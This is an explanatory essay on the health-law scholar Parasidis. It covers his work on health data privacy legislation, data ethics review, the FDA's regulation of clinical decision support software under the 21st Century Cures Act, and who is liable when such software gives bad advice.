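The article is almost certainly a reply to McCoy and colleagues, because the journal publishes short commentaries alongside a main article and Parasidis's four pages come soon after theirs in the same issue. McCoy and colleagues propose six principles for companies that handle personal data of any kind, because even shopping or browsing records can reveal a person's health. Three resemble the Belmont principles: minimizing harm, sharing benefits and burdens fairly, and respecting autonomy. The others are transparency, accountability and inclusion,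 which are meant to guide decisions when the first three conflict. Companies could adopt the principles voluntarily for now, but McCoy and colleagues say laws will eventually be necessary.

Parasidis's article discusses the obstacles to such laws. In their editorial for the issue, Spector-Bagdady and Price say he examines three disputes in depth. One is whether consumers should have a private right of action, which would let them sue companies themselves. Existing law gives them little help. A patient sued the University of Chicago Medical Center and Google because the hospital had shared patient data with the company, but the case failed.

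Another dispute is over preemption, or whether a federal law should override state laws that protect people better. The question has become more important as states have acted on their own. Washington's My Health My Data Act of 2023 covers broad categories of health data, including what companies infer about a person's health. The Future of Privacy Forum (2024) describes similar bills in Nevada, Connecticut and New York, some of which aimed to stop companies from tracking people who visit health care facilities. A weak federal law that overrode such state laws could leave some patients worse off.

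The remaining dispute is over how much power to give the agencies that enforce the law. The Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, already handles some health privacy cases and became much more active on them in 2023. But it also has to police fraud and competition across the economy.

Spector-Bagdady and Price support regulation but point out that Congress has never managed to pass a comprehensive privacy law. They suggest that university hospitals could secure better protection for patients sooner by demanding it in exchange for the data that companies want.

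Federal law has probably not closed the gap in HIPAA as of late 2026. Congress has failed several times to pass either a general privacy law or one for consumer health data, according to EPIC's *Supplemental Written Testimony to the DC Council Health Committee*. In January 2026, EPIC's *Beyond HIPAA* still described a lack of privacy protections that was harming people's health. It also raised the possibility that a single federal judge would undo existing protections for health records.

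### Data ethics in practice

Parasidis has been a member of the NIH's Clinical Data Science IRB since 2019, the year he and his co-authors proposed the new boards. He is also a co-investigator on two NIH-funded data projects that began in 2023. One is a repository for data from Covid-19 testing research with Native American communities and is due to end in 2026. The other, "Developing Ethics Review and Consultation Models for Clinical Data Science Research", is closer in subject to the 2019 article and is due to run until 2030.

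The ethics project is part of a much larger award to Ohio State for turning medical research into better care. The award totaled about $5.5 million in fiscal year 2024, according to NIH RePORTER's *The OSU Center for Clinical and Translational Science*. Parasidis and his colleagues do not seem to have published results from the project yet.

Ohio State's Clinical and Translational Science Institute (CTSI) now offers researchers free advice on the ethics of data science. Ohio State CTSI's *Ethics Consultation* describes help with issues that the regulations may not resolve, including the later effects of a study's results. Researchers can also work through questions in an online tool, which recommends a consultation if the issues are complex. The institute has listed a new approach to ethics review of data science projects among its future plans. These efforts fit the aims of Parasidis's project,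 but Ohio State does not say whether the project led to the services.

The consultations cover some of the wider questions that Parasidis wanted reviewers to ask. But they are optional and only for researchers at Ohio State and Nationwide Children's Hospital, many of whom already need IRB approval. The technology companies and life insurers that worried him in 2019 are not included.

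## How he came to write on clinical algorithms, and what he proposed

Hospitals and technology companies use health data to build clinical algorithms. Parasidis published his long article on the law governing this software in 2018, a year before he and his co-authors called for ethics reviews of health data. His CV gives the dates of his jobs, talks and publications but not his motives, so this account of how he came to write the article is inferred from the record.

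### A start-up and an early lecture

The 2005 article on copyright in application program interfaces is only weakly connected to his later work on clinical algorithms, because copyright was an ordinary subject for a lawyer who had handled intellectual property cases. From 2008, his start-up, Global Health Outcomes, brought him much closer to medical data.

The company used new measures and analytics in research on pat
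outcomes and how well competing treatments work. Parasidis also lists a patent application with Gerasimos Petratos, published on 7 January 2010, for a method of producing "health outcomes indices" and financial derivatives based on them.

A health outcomes index is a number that summarizes how a group of patients is doing, much as a stock index summarizes a market. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, in this case the index. For example, an insurer that would lose money if its diabetic members became sicker could buy a contract that paid out when a diabetes index worsened. Parasidis spoke about this idea at the American Public Health Association's annual meeting in 2011. In 2013 he published a law review article on derivatives in health care and, with Petratos and four others, a paper on a method for calculating the indices.

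The application also gave him a practical stake in what people can patent, the subject of his long 2010 article. In June of that year, the Supreme Court held in *Bilski v. Kappos* that a method of hedging risk in energy markets was an abstract idea and could not be patented. A method of hedging risk with health indices is open to the same objection.

On 3 March 2010, eight years before the article came out, Parasidis gave a lecture titled "Legal and Ethical Issues in Clinical Decision Support Systems" to graduate students in medical informatics at Northwestern University. The lecture is better evidence of his interest in clinical decision support (CDS) than the start-up, which does not show that he worked on CDS, because an index describes a population rather than advising on one patient, as a clinical algorithm does.

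In 2009 Congress passed the HITECH Act, which offered doctors and hospitals money to use electronic health records. Ridgely and Greenberg point out in *Too Many Alerts, Too Much Liability* (2012) that certified systems had to include clinical decision support (CDS) functions. Their article appeared in *Clinical Support Systems for Drug-Drug Interactions* (2012), an issue of the Saint Louis University Journal of Health Law & Policy, while Parasidis was teaching at the university. He did not publish in that issue, but he was then helping to set up Missouri's health information exchange, which moved the kind of records that CDS software reads.

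### The Maryland roundtable and the 2018 article

Parasidis returned to the subject of software in early 2017. In February he lectured to the Moyer Inn of Court, a lawyers' association, on the regulation of medical products "From Snake Oil to the 21st Century Cures Act". In March he moderated a panel at Ohio State on predictive analytics and the law. On 7 April he joined a roundtable on medical automation and robotics at the University of Maryland's law school. According to George Washington University's *Melissa Goldstein Speaks at University of Maryland Law School* (2017), the participants discussed the regulatory issues these technologies raise, with particular attention to electronic health records and clinical decision support.

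The following year, the law school's *Journal of Health Care Law & Policy* published Parasidis's article, "Clinical Decision Support: Elements of a Sensible Legal Framework". The same volume contains a lecture that the health law professor Nicolas Terry gave at Maryland the day before the roundtable. In *Appification, AI, and Healthcare's New Iron Triangle*, Terry (2018) thanks Parasidis for his comments and cites his article as forthcoming. The article may have grown out of the roundtable, or the school may have invited Parasidis because he was already writing it.

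Terry cites the article with other work on long-running problems in health technology, including weak protection for health data outside traditional health care, the difficulty of deciding what counts as a medical device, and strained relations between clinicians and the machines they have to use. Terry expected AI to add problems of its own. Parasidis spoke in September 2020 on an online panel called "Ensuring Responsible Implementation of AI in Healthcare" at a Johns Hopkins University symposium.

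Parasidis's title refers to a legal framework for clinical decision support (CDS). Such a framework has to settle which programs the government should check and who should pay when a program's advice harms a patient. Congress had changed the rules on government checks only months before the roundtable.

### Which software the FDA controls

The FDA has long regulated software inside devices such as pacemakers and drug pumps. In 2013, the agency worked with regulators from other countries to define "software as a medical device", which covers programs that do a medical job on their own (Evans and Ossorio, 2018, *The Challenge of Regulating Clinical Decision Support Software after 21st Century Cures*). The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 then removed several kinds of software from the legal definition of a device, including programs for hospital administration, general wellness and electronic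 patient records.

The act also removed some CDS software, but only if it meets all of these conditions:

- It does not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a diagnostic test or monitoring equipment.
- It displays or analyzes medical information, such as a patient's record or clinical guidelines.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional, not to the patient.
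- It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

A typical drug-interaction alert passes the test. When a doctor prescribes a drug, the program compares it with the patient's other medicines and warns of a dangerous combination. The program uses no image or signal, and the doctor can read the drug label that the warning is based on and decide whether the warning matters for this patient.

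Software that reports a risk score is a device if the doctor cannot see how it calculated the score, so the FDA can require evidence that it works. Suppose a program combines hundreds of items from a patient's record and reports an 80% chance of a serious infection. Even if it uses only ordinary medical information and reports only to doctors, a doctor who cannot see how it reached 80% can only accept the number or ignore it. Disclosing the formula might solve the problem if the developer is keeping it secret, but it will not help much if the formula is too complex for anyone to follow.

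Evans and Ossorio ask whether Congress set a workable standard and whether the basis for CDS software's advice can be explained in terms a doctor can understand. Even a program that doctors understand may be inaccurate. A simple score that relies on outdated research could escape FDA review because doctors can follow its reasoning, while a more accurate but opaque program would remain under FDA control. Doctors also need to know how the developer checked the software's advice against what happened to real patients.

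Evans and Ossorio's questions are mostly about what a doctor can judge before following the advice. Parasidis's work on drugs and devices puts more weight on evidence collected after a product goes on sale. That concern applies strongly to software that passes the Cures Act test, because its developers do not have to report injuries to the FDA as device manufacturers do. The act lets the agency resume regulating a CDS program that is reasonably likely to cause serious harm, but without reports it may struggle to identify such a program. Active surveillance would help it do so. This reasoning extends his argument about other products to software, and his 2018 framework may handle the problem differently.

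### How FDA policy has changed

The FDA has explained how it reads the Cures Act in a series of guidance documents. Guidance does not bind companies or courts, but developers follow it closely because it indicates when the agency is likely to act. MedCity News reported that under an early draft policy, drug-interaction alerts based on approved labeling and the patient's own information needed no FDA clearance. The agency would still evaluate software that told patients to adjust their blood thinner dose after a home test without consulting anyone.

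In a 2019 draft, the FDA considered the risk of the software when deciding what to regulate. Critics replied that the Cures Act did not allow this. In the final version, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (September 2022), the agency instead read "recommendations" narrowly. Software did not qualify for the exemption if it gave a doctor one specific answer or a risk score for a particular disease, or if it was meant for urgent decisions. The agency was worried about automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's suggestion too readily, which is stronger when there is little time to think. It also wanted developers to describe in plain language how their algorithms worked and how they had tested them.

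Bradley Merrill Thompson, a lawyer at Epstein Becker Green, told RAPS, a regulatory affairs organization, that the guidance overrode Congress and greatly expanded the FDA's authority. He had a point about single answers, since the Cures Act doesn't require software to offer a doctor several options. The FDA's position on urgent decisions is easier to defend, because a doctor with no time to review the basis for a recommendation will probably rely primarily on the software.

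The agency relaxed its position in January 2026. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) states that the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other conditions. Such software is still legally a device, so a later administration could start enforcing the rules without a new law. The change does not help the developer of an opaque risk score, because Congress set the requirement that doctors be able to review the basis for a recommendation.

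The 2026 policy makes Parasidis's case for surveillance more relevant. If the FDA checks fewer programs before doctors use them, more of the safety evidence has to be gathered while they are in use. The data ethics review boards he proposed in 2019 could also examine how a developer uses patients' data, whether or not the product is a device.

Changes in guidance may affect hospitals less than the legal dispute suggests. *Bridging the gap*, a viewpoint in *The Lancet Digital Health*, describes health systems that know some of their CDS software falls under FDA oversight but carry on as before because the rules are ambiguous and the agency does little to enforce them.

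### Who is responsible for a mistake

A patient harmed by bad software advice might sue the clinician, the hospital or the developer. A malpractice suit against a clinician depends on whether the clinician acted as a reasonable professional would have, and following a computer's advice is not automatically a defense. The hospital may be liable for its employees' mistakes, or for its own carelessness in choosing, installing or maintaining the software.

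Suing the developer is harder. Under strict product liability, a manufacturer can owe compensation for a defective product even if it was careful. But courts have been reluctant to apply product liability to software, according to Evans and Pasquale's *Product Liability Suits for FDA-Regulated AI/ML Software* (2022), a chapter in the same book as Parasidis and Kramer's on device registries. Evans and Pasquale suggest that state courts could become more likely to treat a program as a product if the FDA regulates it as a medical device.

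If so, the Cures Act test affects compensation as well as safety checks. If software passes the test, its developer avoids the FDA's device rules, and an injured patient loses one argument for strict liability. The developer can also argue that the doctor could have reviewed the recommendation and should have noticed the mistake. That argument is reasonable for a drug-interaction alert with a clear explanation, but less so if the doctor has two minutes to read several pages of explanation.

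Device status can protect a developer from some lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court barred most state-law claims about the safety of devices with premarket approval, the FDA's strictest route. Developers of devices cleared through the quicker 510(k) route generally do not get that protection.

Liability can also make software worse, as it can with drug-interaction alerts. A developer that fears a lawsuit over a missing warning has a reason to include even trivial ones. Doctors who see too many alerts start to dismiss them, and may dismiss one that matters. A hospital could switch off the least useful alerts, but it would risk a suit if a patient later suffered an interaction that one of them covered. An agreed list of the interactions that deserve a warning would give developers and hospitals some protection if courts accepted it as evidence of reasonable care.
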